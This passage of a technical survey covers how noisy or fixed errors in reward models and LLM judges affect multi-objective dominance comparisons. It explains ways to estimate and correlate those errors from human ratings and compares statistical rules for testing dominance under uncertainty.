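GSEMO, a variant of SEMO that can flip several bits at once, performs badly under this noise because it immediately deletes every candidate that a new one appears to dominate. Whenever a new candidate gets the bonus, only the existing candidates that also have it survive, about a fraction p of the population. For any constant p between 0 and 1, the expected time to cover the front grows exponentially with the size of the front.

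NSGA-II, which introduced the fast sorting procedure described earlier, copes much better. In each generation it combines μ existing candidates with μ new ones, sorts them into fronts, and fills the next population from the best front downwards until it has μ candidates. If a whole front does not fit, it selects the candidates whose scores are farthest from those of their neighbours. Candidates without the bonus end up in lower fronts but can survive if enough places remain.

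Dang and colleagues prove this for LeadingOnesTrailingZeroes, a problem that rewards a long run of ones at the start of the string and a long run of zeros at the end. If p is a constant below 1/2 and the population is somewhat larger than 4(n + 1)/(1 − 2p), NSGA-II covers the front in an expected number of generations of order n². For p = 1/4, 9(n + 1) candidates are enough.

The guarantee fails when p exceeds 1/2. More than half of the 2μ candidates then typically have the bonus, so they fill all μ places and push out every candidate without it, however good. For p between 1/2 and about 0.53, Dang and colleagues prove that NSGA-II without crossover almost certainly needs exponentially many generations if its population size is proportional to n. In their experiments, which included crossover, NSGA-II covered the front in every run at p = 0.4 and in no run at p = 0.5 or 0.6. On the easier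 OneMinMax problem, it succeeded at all three noise levels.

Normally distributed noise was harder to handle because it affected every evaluation. With strings of 40 bits and noise with standard deviation 5, NSGA-II covered the front in 96% of runs on LeadingOnesTrailingZeroes and 70% on OneMinMax. At a standard deviation of 10, the rates were 10% and 4%, and at 20 it never succeeded. The noise added the same random amount to both criteria. The paper leaves open whether NSGA-II would perform better with independent noise on each criterion.

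### Why these guarantees do not cover repeated mistakes

A deterministic reward model differs from the version of SEMO, analyzed by Dinot and colleagues, that keeps first scores. In their analysis, a string keeps its score only while it stays in the population. If SEMO loses a string and later creates it again, SEMO evaluates the new copy again, and the new score is correct with probability 1 − p. A deterministic reward model would give the new copy the same score as before, even if that score was wrong.

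Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, show how important these fresh evaluations are. They study a search with one criterion that keeps a single string, mutates it, and accepts the new string if its score is at least as high. When the algorithm keeps first scores, it can tolerate noise in a constant share of evaluations and still finish in an expected time of order n². It recovers from errors in two ways:

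- **If the current score is too low,** mutation sometimes produces an exact copy of the string. The copy gets a fresh score, and if that score is correct, the copy replaces the original.
- **If the current score is too high,** the search eventually produces a string whose true score is at least as high as the false one.

The first way does not work with a deterministic reward model, because an exact copy gets the same low score. The second works only if some candidate can reach the false score. In the models with bit-flip noise, this is always possible because every false score is the true score of some other string. But a reward model can give a score that is not any candidate's true score, like D's helpfulness score of 1.1 in the earlier example. Dinot and colleagues raise a similar concern about noise added directly to scores. They doubt that their results extend to it and suspect that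 rescoring would then be the better strategy, but rescoring does not correct a fixed error.

Some theorists study fixed errors, known as "frozen noise" in *Plus Strategies are Exponentially Slower for Planted Optima of Random Height* (2024). Friedrich, Kötzing and colleagues (2022) study the closest match to a reward model in *Theoretical Study of Optimizing Rugged Landscapes with the cGA*. They score each string on one criterion, its number of ones, and add a random error that is independent for each string and never changes.

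Fixed errors stop a simple local search almost immediately. The search flips one bit at a time and accepts the new string if its score is no lower, so it tends to accept strings with larger and larger positive errors. It soon reaches a string whose error is so large that no neighbouring string can match its score. For one type of error distribution, Friedrich and colleagues prove that the search almost certainly moves to a better string no more than log²(n) times, even if the errors have a small, constant variance. The search therefore makes almost no progress from its random starting point, where about half of the bits are ones.

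Another algorithm, the compact genetic algorithm (cGA), does much better under normally distributed fixed errors. It stores a probability for each bit rather than a current string. In each round, it samples two strings and moves the probabilities slightly towards the one with the higher score. With small enough steps, it reaches strings in which almost all bits are ones, even if the errors have a large variance. Friedrich and colleagues prove that it almost never samples the same string twice before getting there. Each evaluation therefore has a new, independent error, and the errors tend to cancel out.

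Like the cGA, reinforcement learning of a language model adjusts the probabilities from which it samples, and the model rarely produces the same long response twice. If each response's error were unrelated to the others, many errors would cancel out during training. But a reward model calculates its scores from the text, so similar responses are likely to get similar errors. If it overrates long answers, for example, every new long answer gets an inflated score, and sampling more of them does not cancel the error.

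## Measuring each reward model's error and how errors correlate

The error rates in the previous section depend on τ, the standard deviation of the difference errors, and on the assumption that errors on different criteria are independent. A developer can estimate τ and test for independence using human ratings of responses that were not in the reward model's training data. Raters should score each criterion separately, and the analysis should compare only responses to the same prompt.

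### Agreement within a prompt

The usual check on a reward model or language-model judge is the correlation between its scores and human ratings over a whole dataset. This correlation can be high even when the scores are poor at separating responses to the same prompt. Some prompts get better responses than others from every model, and a judge that detects only these differences between prompts will still agree with the ratings to some extent.

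Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses, three from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and the reference scores came with the data. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47 over all responses. It fell to 0.27 when Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets.

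The task was best-of-N selection, which means generating N responses and keeping the one with the highest score. GPT-5's choices achieved 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice. It chose the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores, so the overall correlation mostly reflected differences that don't affect the choice between responses to the same prompt.

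Easy comparisons also inflate a judge's measured accuracy. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82, and the share of pairs ranked correctly rose from 67.6% to 88.2%. But GPT-5 was no better than before at separating the four original responses. A test set should therefore contain the kind of candidates the pipeline will compare, which are often several samples from one policy.

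Judges differ a lot on this measure. On 500 of the prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and achieved 69% of the possible improvement, while Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.23 and achieved 19%. The reference scores also contain errors, so all these figures probably understate the judges' accuracy.

Ties were a large part of GPT-5's problem. It used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs. In best-of-N selection, a tie for the top score leads to a random choice. A tie can do more harm in a dominance comparison, because the result then depends only on the other criterion. Suppose a is truly more helpful and b is truly more harmless, and that two independent judges each tie on 66.5% of pairs and get 67.6% of the rest right. One response then appears to dominate the other in about 50% of these pairs. The trade-off appears in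 only 6%, and the judges tie on both criteria in the other 44%.

Asking a judge to compare responses directly can break these ties. In a test with two responses per prompt, it reduced Landesberg's tie rate from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the possible improvement it achieved from 21% to 61%. But it did worse than separate scoring in a stricter test that used four responses and also counted the cost. Another option is to show the judge the whole group at once. When Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this with machine translations in *GRRM*, the share of pairs that Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered correctly rose from 56% to 70%. Separate scoring did so badly partly because their measure counts a tie between translations of unequal quality as a mistake.

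### Estimating the difference error from human ratings

Suppose two people independently rate every response in the test set on one criterion. For each pair of responses to the same prompt, taken in random order, let d be the difference in learned scores and let h₁ and h₂ be the differences in the two people's ratings. The reward model's scale is arbitrary, so the first step is to find how many reward-model points correspond to one point of human rating:

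b = cov(d, h) / cov(h₁, h₂),

where h is the average of h₁ and h₂. The variance of the difference error, in human rating points, is then

τ² = var(d)/b² − cov(h₁, h₂).

The covariance between the two people's differences estimates the variance of the true differences, because independent rating errors do not contribute to it. After rescaling, the learned difference is the true difference plus an error. If that error is uncorrelated with the true difference, subtracting the variance of the true differences from the variance of the rescaled learned differences gives the variance of the error.

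In an invented example, var(d) is 2.0, cov(d, h) is 0.6 and cov(h₁, h₂) is 0.5. This gives b = 1.2 and τ = 0.94. The standard deviation of the true differences is 0.71, so a typical error is larger than a typical true difference.

It would be simpler to subtract the human differences from the rescaled learned ones, but that would count the raters' mistakes, which are large, as the reward model's error. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) estimate a reliability of 0.73 for the average of three human ratings in HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses. Reliability is the share of variance that does not come from rating error. A reliability of 0.73 for three raters implies about 0.47 for one, so more than half of the variance in a single rating is noise.

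A developer who knows only r, the within-prompt correlation between the learned and true scores, can still estimate the relative size of the difference errors. Their standard deviation is √(1/r² − 1) times that of the true differences. If we treat Landesberg's reference scores as true, this factor is about 1.0 for GPT-5.2 and 3.6 for GPT-5. Using GPT-5's overall correlation of 0.47 instead would give a factor of only 1.9.

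Each criterion needs its own error estimate. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges agreed fairly well on explicit features, such as whether a response refused a request, and less well on other safety criteria. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate responses on ten safety rules, then checked how often each rule gave a higher rating to the response that people preferred. Rules whose ratings were spread more evenly over the scale were less accurate, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.96 on two datasets, which makes an even spread an easily computed warning sign. But accuracy was measured against people's overall preferences, so a perfectly scored privacy rule would still look inaccurate if privacy rarely decided the preference.

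The choice of accuracy measure also matters. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) counted how often judges gave exactly the same rating as people. On HelpSteer2, three language-model judges did so between 39% and 55% of the time. Giving every response the same fixed ratings would have matched people 60% of the time, even though fixed ratings cannot rank one candidate above another.

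Other judges are a poor substitute for human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges agreed with one another more than with humans on all seven datasets with graded ratings. On HelpSteer2, agreement was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Pairs from the same prompt share candidates, so they are not independent. Landesberg therefore calculates the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts. A developer should also repeat the measurement as training changes the policy, because the new responses may contain more of the features that the reward model overrates.

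### Errors shared by two candidates

If the score errors of two candidates on one criterion each have standard deviation σ and their correlation is c, the variance of the difference error is

σ² + σ² − 2cσ² = 2σ²(1 − c).

With c = 0, this gives the standard deviation of 1.41σ used earlier. With c = 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.63σ, because most of the error raises or lowers both scores together.

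Reward models seem to share a lot of error in this way. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that 34% to 64% of the variance in six reward models' scores on HelpSteer2 lay between prompts, compared with about zero for human ratings of the same responses. The reward models gave higher scores to all the responses to some prompts, although people did not rate those responses higher on average. This part of the score cancels when comparing responses to the same prompt, like the constants C(x) described earlier.

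Estimating τ directly from score differences, as above, is therefore better than measuring the errors in individual scores and multiplying by 1.41. With c = 0.8, the indirect method would overestimate τ by a factor of 2.2.

The shared part of the scores can be useful for other tasks. On the original HelpSteer dataset, where people did rate responses to some prompts higher than responses to others, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the 30% of responses with the highest scores across all prompts. Subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score left every within-prompt ranking unchanged but lowered the mean helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. In a separate training experiment, the reward model with the best within-prompt accuracy (76.1%, against 75.3% for another version) selected responses that people rated 0.12 points lower. For dominance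 comparisons within a prompt, the model with the better within-prompt accuracy would still be the natural choice.

However, cancellation doesn't always make the ordering more accurate, because responses similar enough to share most of their errors probably also have similar true scores. If the error in the score difference and the true difference both halve, the reward model is no more likely to order the responses correctly. GPT-5 correctly ordered 98.2% of Landesberg's pairs when one response was deliberately unhelpful, but only 67.6% when the responses were similar, even though errors may well have cancelled more in the similar pairs.

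### Errors shared by two criteria

Errors can also be shared between criteria. For example, a confident, well-formatted response might get too high a score for both helpfulness and harmlessness. These errors don't cancel, because a dominance comparison never subtracts one criterion from another. They push both score differences in the same direction, which can make the response appear to dominate another when it doesn't.

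Let ρ be the correlation between the difference errors on two criteria. If two candidates are equally good on both, a given one of them appears to dominate when both difference errors favour it. For normal errors, this has probability

1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

The formula can be derived geometrically. After each error is divided by its standard deviation, the second can be written as ρ times the first plus √(1 − ρ²) times an independent normal variable z. Plotted against each other, the first error and z form a circular cloud of points. The points where both errors are positive fill a wedge with its tip at the centre and an angle of π/2 + arcsin(ρ). The probability that both errors are positive is this angle divided by 2π. The total probability of false dominance is twice as large, because either candidate could appear to dominate.

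In the table's third and fourth columns, one candidate is truly better by τ on both criteria. In the last column, each candidate is truly better by τ on a different criterion.

| ρ | False dominance between equal candidates | True dominance appears | Dominance appears reversed | Trade-off looks like dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 33% | 69% | 0.4% | 19% |
| 0 | 50% | 71% | 2.5% | 27% |
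| 0.5 | 67% | 75% | 6% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 80% | 12% | 32% |
| 1 | 100% | 84% | 16% | 32% |

Positive correlation has the benefit of making true dominance appear more often, but it raises the chance of a reversal much faster in relative terms, from 2.5% to 16%. When ρ reaches 1, the two criteria contain the same error, so the second no longer provides any check on the first.

Correlated errors do the most damage when there are many criteria. When every pair of difference errors has a correlation of 0.5 and the candidates are equal, the probability of false dominance is 2/(K + 1) for K criteria. Errors with this correlation can be built from K + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, one for each criterion and one that is subtracted from all the others. The errors all have the same sign only if the subtracted draw is the smallest or largest of the K + 1. With ten criteria, false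 dominance occurs in 18% of candidate pairs, compared with 0.2% if the errors were independent.

*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), which trains models on rewards made up of many criteria, treats the judge's noise as independent across criteria. The noise variance of an equally weighted average of M criteria is then 1/M of the variance for one criterion. If the noise in each pair of criteria has correlation ρ, the fraction is ρ + (1 − ρ)/M, which never falls below ρ however many criteria there are. For ten criteria and ρ = 0.5, 55% of the variance remains instead of 10%.

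### Evidence that criteria share errors

Judges' scores on different criteria often move together. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 GPT-4o judgements and found that correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on one underlying factor, with loadings of about 0.8, while safety and conciseness hardly did. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) reports that, for popular judges on the same benchmark, the factors behind most criteria had correlations above 0.93.

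These figures alone do not show that the errors correlate. In the human ratings of *HelpSteer2* (2024), helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, presumably because an incorrect answer is rarely helpful. An accurate reward model should reproduce this correlation. Suppose that the learned score differences on two criteria have a correlation of 0.6, and that true differences and errors contribute equally to their variance. The errors then have a correlation of 0.3 if the true differences have a correlation of 0.9, but 0.7 if the true differences have a correlation of 0.5. The rate of false dominance between equal candidates would be 60% in the first case and 75% in the second.

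In Sunkavalli's essay study, the 12 judges gave each Portuguese essay five scores for different writing skills. Sunkavalli chose the main analyses before collecting the data. To try to remove the real correlation, Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that accounts for each essay's overall quality, each judge's severity and each skill's difficulty, then calculated the correlations between the residuals for different skills. Educational researchers call this kind of correlation halo, because an overall impression influences the separate scores.

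The average correlation was 0.26, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. If the errors in score differences had these correlations, one of two equal candidates would falsely dominate the other on two criteria in 55% to 66% of pairs. The raw scores had much higher correlations, from 0.48 to 0.79, but Sunkavalli warns that these mostly reflect real correlation between students' skills. Some of the remaining 0.26 may also reflect real correlation, because the statistical model removes one overall quality per essay, not the true score on each skill.

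Sunkavalli's judges at first looked slightly worse than people, because trained raters of a different, English set of essays had a halo close to zero and raters of another English set had 0.26. Sunkavalli then had the judges score those English essays on the same traits and analysed all the scores together. The judges' median halo was 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on the other, while the human raters ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. The human figures rose only because the analysis now included the judges, so halo figures from studies with different calibrations are not comparable. Sunkavalli added the joint analysis after seeing the first result and considers the comparison with people unresolved.

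If human raters show a halo effect, a reward model trained on their ratings may learn it too, and checking the model against new ratings from the same people would not reveal the error. Having different people rate each criterion would help.

Separate scoring also helps reduce halo in language-model judges. When Sunkavalli asked six of the cheaper judges to score each skill in a separate request, halo fell for five of them, and the median across the six fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This may not make the scores much more accurate overall. Rao and Callison-Burch reached the same main conclusions about accuracy whether judges scored one criterion at a time or a whole list at once.

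### Leaks from one criterion to another

Halo can also produce false dominance with no random error. Suppose a truly leads b by 1.0 on helpfulness and trails by 0.5 on harmlessness, and each of two judges gives 60% of the weight to its intended criterion and 40% to the other. Candidate a then scores 0.4 higher than b on the helpfulness judge and 0.1 higher on the harmlessness judge, so a appears to dominate although b is more harmless. This error depends on the true scores, so a formula that treats errors as independent of them will not describe it.

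In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested directly for such leaks. They started with 1,000 texts and used GPT-4 to make 18 kinds of edit, each meant to damage one quality and leave unrelated ones alone. Changing the order of sentences, for instance, should lower the score for coherence but not for grammar. Even GPT-4 confused criteria when it judged the edited texts. On news summaries, GPT-3.5's scores for different qualities also correlated more strongly with each other than human experts' scores did.

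The judges in that study are old, but the test is easy to repeat with a current reward model. A developer could add a piece of dangerous advice to a response without changing how well it answers the question, and see whether the helpfulness score changes. Making edits that affect only one criterion is difficult, so people should check a sample of them.

### Shared networks and response length

Reward models that score several criteria often use most of the same parameters for every criterion. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design. All the criteria share one internal representation, a list of numbers f, and only the final layer differs. Criterion k has its own weights, w_k, and its score is w_k · f, the sum of the products of matching entries.

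If the network misrepresents a response, so that f is wrong by Δ, the score on each criterion k is wrong by w_k · Δ. Criteria with similar weight vectors therefore have similar errors. When Δ is equally likely to point in any direction, the correlation between the errors on two criteria equals the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. Helpfulness and correctness would probably get similar weight vectors if their training ratings had a correlation of 0.94.

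This argument is based on the network's design rather than a measurement. Using a separate network for each criterion might reduce the correlation, but it could also make each score less accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that training several outputs on one network improved the scores, and their 7-billion-parameter model outperformed a 70-billion-parameter baseline.

Response length is another possible source of shared error. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on preference data after swapping the labels on some of the pairs. Swapping half of the labels, which leaves no information about quality, raised the correlation between score and length from 0.16 to 0.39. Two reward models trained on poor labels for different criteria could therefore both overrate long responses.

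Length can also push scores on different criteria in opposite directions. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) describes a harmlessness reward model whose scores correlated with length at about −0.3. Some of this correlation may reflect real differences in harmlessness, since a short refusal is often harmless.

Length alone would probably have a modest effect on dominance. If two reward models' errors are related only through length, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with length. If both correlations with length are 0.39, the errors have a correlation of 0.15, and false dominance would occur in about 55% of pairs of equal candidates. If they are 0.39 and −0.3, the errors have a correlation of −0.12, and the rate would be about 46%.

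### Estimating the correlation between errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a method that also works for criteria. Several models rated how well résumés matched jobs. The researchers subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and calculated the correlations between the residuals of different models. Correlation between models matters for ensembles, which a later section covers. To estimate the correlation between two criteria, a developer can apply the same idea to pairs of responses:

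1. Divide each learned score difference by its criterion's b, which converts it to human rating points.
2. Subtract one person's rating difference for helpfulness from the learned helpfulness difference. For harmlessness, use a different person's ratings.
3. Calculate the covariance between the two residuals over all the pairs.
4. Divide it by the product of the two criteria's τ values, estimated as above.

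The second step uses different people because a single rater's mistakes could affect both residuals. If someone underrates a response on both criteria, both learned scores look too high, and the reward models appear to share an error that the rater made.

The fourth step is necessary because rating errors make the residuals more variable. Suppose the covariance is 0.45 and the τ values are 0.94 and 0.80, which gives ρ = 0.60. If rating errors add 0.56 to the variance of each residual, the ordinary correlation between the residuals is only 0.34. A developer who used that figure would expect false dominance in 61% of comparisons between equal candidates, but the true rate is 70%.

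## Testing for dominance when scores are uncertain

A developer who has measured the errors in score differences can use them to decide how far to trust an apparent dominance. There are several rules for doing this, and they can disagree about the same pair. In an invented example, response a leads response b by 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness, and each lead has a standard error of 0.5. For a reward model, this standard error is the τ of the earlier sections, which a developer can estimate from human ratings or an ensemble. If the developer compares only the scores and ignores the standard errors, a dominates b.

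### The probability of dominance

One option is to replace the yes-or-no verdict with a probability. Teich (2001), in *Pareto-Front Exploration with Uncertain Objectives*, worked this out for scores that vary within known intervals. In the same year Hughes, in *Evolutionary Multi-objective Ranking with Uncertainty and Noise*, treated normally distributed noise. If d_k is the observed lead on criterion k and SE_k its standard error, the normal version is

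P(a dominates b) = Φ(d_1/SE_1) × Φ(d_2/SE_2) × … × Φ(d_K/SE_K).

For the example, this is Φ(1.8) × Φ(0.8) = 0.96 × 0.79 = 0.76. If each score instead had a uniform error that gave the same standard error, the answer would be 0.75, so the shape of the distribution hardly matters here. It matters for large leads, because with these bounded errors the two scores' intervals would not overlap for any lead above about 1.22, and the lead would be certain. But a reward model's errors have no known bound. In the earlier example with four candidates, most errors were no larger than 0.2, but D's helpfulness error was 0.9.

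Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the errors on different criteria are independent. Khosravi, Raß and Teich (2019), in *Efficient Computation of Probabilistic Dominance in Robust Multi-Objective Optimization*, consider this the method's main limitation and compare each criterion's probability with a threshold separately. For the example pair, the probability stays between 0.75 and 0.79 whatever the correlation. Correlation matters more when the leads are small. If both observed leads are zero, the formula gives 0.25, which is too low when the errors are positively correlated.

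The formula also assumes a flat prior, under which every size of true difference is equally plausible before the scores are seen. In practice, small differences are usually more common than large ones. Suppose the true differences on each criterion are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as that of the errors. Then, on average, half of any observed lead is error, and the probability for the example pair falls from 0.76 to 0.64.

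Finally, the formula needs accurate standard errors. Fieldsend and Everson simulated two candidates, one of them truly better by 0.1 on both criteria, and evaluated each ten times with a noise variance of 0.5 on one criterion and 0.1 on the other. The formula gave a probability of dominance of 0.63 with the true variances, but 0.56 with variances estimated from the ten evaluations. The probability of the reverse dominance rose from 0.04 to 0.06. Chance error in the averages had a larger effect than error in the variance estimates. If the observed leads had equalled the true leads of 0.1, the formula would have given only 0.47 with the true variances.

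To remedy this, they pool the variance estimates from all the candidates evaluated so far. In their simulations, the pooled estimate soon settled near the true variance, while separate estimates for each candidate still fluctuated after 30 evaluations each. If the noise changes during the search, they multiply the weight of older evidence by a factor such as 0.95 at every update. Estimating one τ from many prompts also pools data and has the same weakness. A single τ is too small for any kind of response on which the reward model makes larger errors.

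### Keeping an archive of good candidates

Many search algorithms keep an archive of the best candidates found so far. Fieldsend and Everson adapt the archive to uncertain scores with two rules, which share a confidence level α:

- **Adding.** Add up the probabilities that each archive member dominates the new candidate. Accept the candidate only if the total is below 1 − α.
- **Deleting.** After accepting a candidate, calculate the same total for each existing member. Delete any member whose total is α or more.

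With α = 0.9, a new candidate needs a total below 0.1, while an existing member can stay until its total reaches 0.9. The result can therefore depend on the order of arrival. In the example, a dominates b with probability 0.76, so b is rejected if a is already in the archive, but both stay if b arrives first.

The totals also grow with the size of the archive. With two criteria, a candidate whose observed scores equal those of four other members has a total of 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the rule deletes it even though each of the four has only a 25% chance of dominating it. Fieldsend and Everson suggest that the rule could use the highest single probability instead of the total when the archive is large. The rule might then keep a candidate that many others almost certainly dominate, each with a probability just under α.

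The probabilistic dominance rules were tested on a problem with three criteria and a budget of 25,000 evaluations. One search used these rules and evaluated each candidate five times. The other used ordinary dominance and evaluated each candidate once. The second search reported many scores that no candidate could truly achieve, and its candidates were on average further from the true Pareto front. Because the searches differed both in their rules and in how often they evaluated each candidate, the experiment does not show how much the rules contributed to the difference.

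### Margins and intervals

A simpler rule requires a minimum lead on every criterion. If the minimum is 0.5, the example pair fails because a leads by only 0.4 on harmlessness.

A margin is easy to apply, but its strictness depends on the size of the errors. If two candidates are truly equal on a criterion, the first will lead the second by at least 0.5 in 16% of cases when the standard error is 0.5, and in 2% when it is 0.25. Reward models also have arbitrary scales, so 0.5 points may be a large lead on one model and a trivial one on another. It is therefore safer to set the margin as a multiple of each criterion's τ, and to set it again after retraining the reward model.

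Limbourg (2005), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Problems with Epistemic Uncertainty*, uses intervals. The method is meant for uncertainty that comes from ignorance about the system, which further runs of the same model cannot reduce. On one criterion, Limbourg distinguishes two relations between intervals:

- **Certain dominance:** the lower end of one interval is above the upper end of the other.
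- **Uncertain dominance:** both ends of one interval are at least as high as the corresponding ends of the other, and the intervals are not identical.

For example, [0.4, 0.9] beats [0.3, 0.7] under the uncertain relation but not under the certain one. If one interval lies strictly inside the other, neither relation holds.

Requiring the two scores' intervals not to overlap is stricter than testing their difference. If the example pair's errors are independent, a 95% interval for each score extends 0.69 on either side. The intervals separate only when the lead exceeds 1.39, so a would fail on helpfulness too. A one-sided test of the difference at the 5% level needs a lead of only 0.82. If the candidates' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the interval requirement needs a lead nearly four times as large as the test does, because it doesn't account for the shared error that cancels in the difference.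 An interval for the difference avoids this problem.

A rule for several criteria must also specify how to treat an undecided criterion. Under Limbourg's strong dominance, any undecided criterion prevents dominance, while weak dominance allows undecided criteria as long as the candidate wins on at least one criterion and loses on none.

Weak dominance can produce cycles. Suppose three candidates have scores (1.2, 0.6, 0), (0, 1.2, 0.6) and (0.6, 0, 1.2), and any difference below 1 counts as undecided. The first candidate beats the second on the first criterion, the second beats the third on the second criterion, and the third beats the first on the third criterion. All the other differences are 0.6 and therefore undecided. Every candidate is weakly dominated, so the front is empty and non-dominated sorting cannot start.

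### Requiring a significant lead on every criterion

The conjunction test, which statisticians call an intersection-union test, checks each criterion separately and accepts dominance only if every check succeeds. At the 5% level, this means

d_k / SE_k > 1.645 for every criterion k.

In the example, helpfulness passes with a ratio of 1.8, but harmlessness fails with a ratio of 0.8. We therefore cannot conclude from the data that a dominates b.

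Comparing one pair requires no correction for testing several criteria, because the claim is that a is better on *all* of them. A correction is usually needed because each extra test is another chance of a false positive. Here, if the claim is false, a is not better on at least one criterion. A false positive requires a to pass the test on that criterion, which happens at most 5% of the time when each test is run at the 5% level. Requiring a to pass the other tests as well can only lower this rate. The argument works for any number of criteria and any correlation between their errors.

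Clinical researchers use the same test when a drug must improve several outcomes. *Power and sample size for clinical trials when efficacy is required* confirms that the combined test keeps the error rate of the individual tests, and that its power (the probability of detecting a real advantage) is no higher than that of the least powerful individual test. The US drug regulator, the FDA, also includes trials that require a benefit on every primary outcome in its list of cases where the error rate is not inflated or needs no statistical adjustment.

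Loosening the individual tests can raise the false-positive rate well above 5%. If a and b are equal on both criteria and the errors are independent, a passes both 5% tests only 0.25% of the time, and testing each criterion at the 22% level would raise this to 5%. But if a were far more helpful than b and exactly as harmless, it would pass the helpfulness test almost every time and the harmlessness test 22% of the time, so the false-positive rate would be about 22%. The plain comparison is the extreme case, equivalent to testing each criterion at the 50% level.

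The test has low power at the 5% level. Suppose a's true advantage is 2.5τ on every criterion and the errors are independent. The test detects it 80% of the time with one criterion, 65% with two and 34% with five. With five criteria, 80% power would require an advantage of about 3.4τ on each.

True ties are an even bigger problem for this test than for the plain comparison. If a is far more helpful than b and exactly as harmless, it passes at most 5% of the time. A developer who wants to accept such cases can test whether a is better on at least one chosen criterion and not worse by more than a tolerable amount on the others. If a loss of up to 0.5 on harmlessness is tolerable, the test adds 0.5 to the observed lead of 0.4. The sum of 0.9 exceeds the required 0.82, so a passes. The tolerance should be small, because small losses in harmlessness could add up over a series of comparisons.

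The rules give these results for the example pair:

| Rule | Helpfulness (lead 0.9) | Harmlessness (lead 0.4) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | Ahead | Ahead | a dominates |
| Probability of dominance | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Margin of 0.5 | Pass | Fail | Undecided |
| Conjunction test at 5% | Pass | Fail | Undecided |
| Separate 95% intervals | Fail | Fail | Undecided |
| Better on helpfulness, at most 0.5 worse on harmlessness | Pass | Pass | a preferred |

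The probability of 0.76 is high enough to accept dominance if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.9. A threshold of 0.95 is stricter than the conjunction test at 5%, because the product of the per-criterion probabilities can reach 0.95 only if each of them does. A pair that barely passes the conjunction test on two criteria has a dominance probability of about 0.90, which is below the threshold.

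### Testing a whole front

Finding a front requires comparing many pairs, so a correction is necessary here. With 16 candidates there are 120 pairs, and either member of a pair could falsely appear to dominate the other, so there are 240 possible false claims. To keep the probability of making any false claim below 5%, the simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 5% by 240. Each lead must then exceed 3.53 standard errors instead of 1.645. With two criteria and a true advantage of 2.5τ on each, the test would detect dominance in about 2% of pairs, compared with 65% without the correction.

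Few training pipelines need such a strong guarantee. For building preference pairs, it is more useful to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of wrong pairs among those accepted. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is a standard way to do this. It needs one p-value per pair, which for the conjunction test is the largest of the pair's p-values across the criteria. The example pair has p-values of 0.04 and 0.21 on its two criteria, so the procedure uses 0.21.

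A candidate that no other candidate significantly dominates may still not be on the true front, because the test may have lacked power. To show that a candidate is on the front, a developer needs evidence that it is better than each of the others on at least one criterion.

### Choosing what to evaluate again

When new evaluations are informative, an undecided pair can be a reason to collect more data. The rule that Budszuhn and colleagues propose uses the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing from the observed data. For each candidate outside the front, it works as follows:

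1. Generate 100 plausible values of the candidate's mean scores by adding randomly drawn errors to the observed mean. With N evaluations, N − 1 of the errors in each draw come from the candidate's own evaluations and one comes from a pool of recent errors on other candidates.
2. Do the same for the members of the front, and count how often the candidate's plausible mean dominates each member's.
3. Take the highest of these probabilities. Evaluate the candidate again only if it lies between a lower threshold, such as 0.1, and an upper one, such as 0.9.

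A candidate evaluated only once has no observed spread of its own, so the method uses the pool to estimate its noise. This avoids the many extra evaluations needed to score every poor candidate a second time. The method assumes that the noise is similar for all candidates, but not that it is normally distributed.

Budszuhn and colleagues compared the bootstrap rule with three alternatives in simulations with 50,000 evaluations. Under normal noise, the bootstrap rule performed best in 549 of 1,980 cases, second to an algorithm that keeps re-evaluating the current front (609). Under skewed noise that could make a candidate look only slightly better than it was, the bootstrap rule was best in 1,194 of 3,600 cases. Using a fixed number of evaluations per candidate was best in 1,614, and within that approach a single evaluation usually worked best. The two kinds of noise had the same standard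 deviations, so the size of the largest overestimates can matter more than the typical error, and τ alone does not describe that size.

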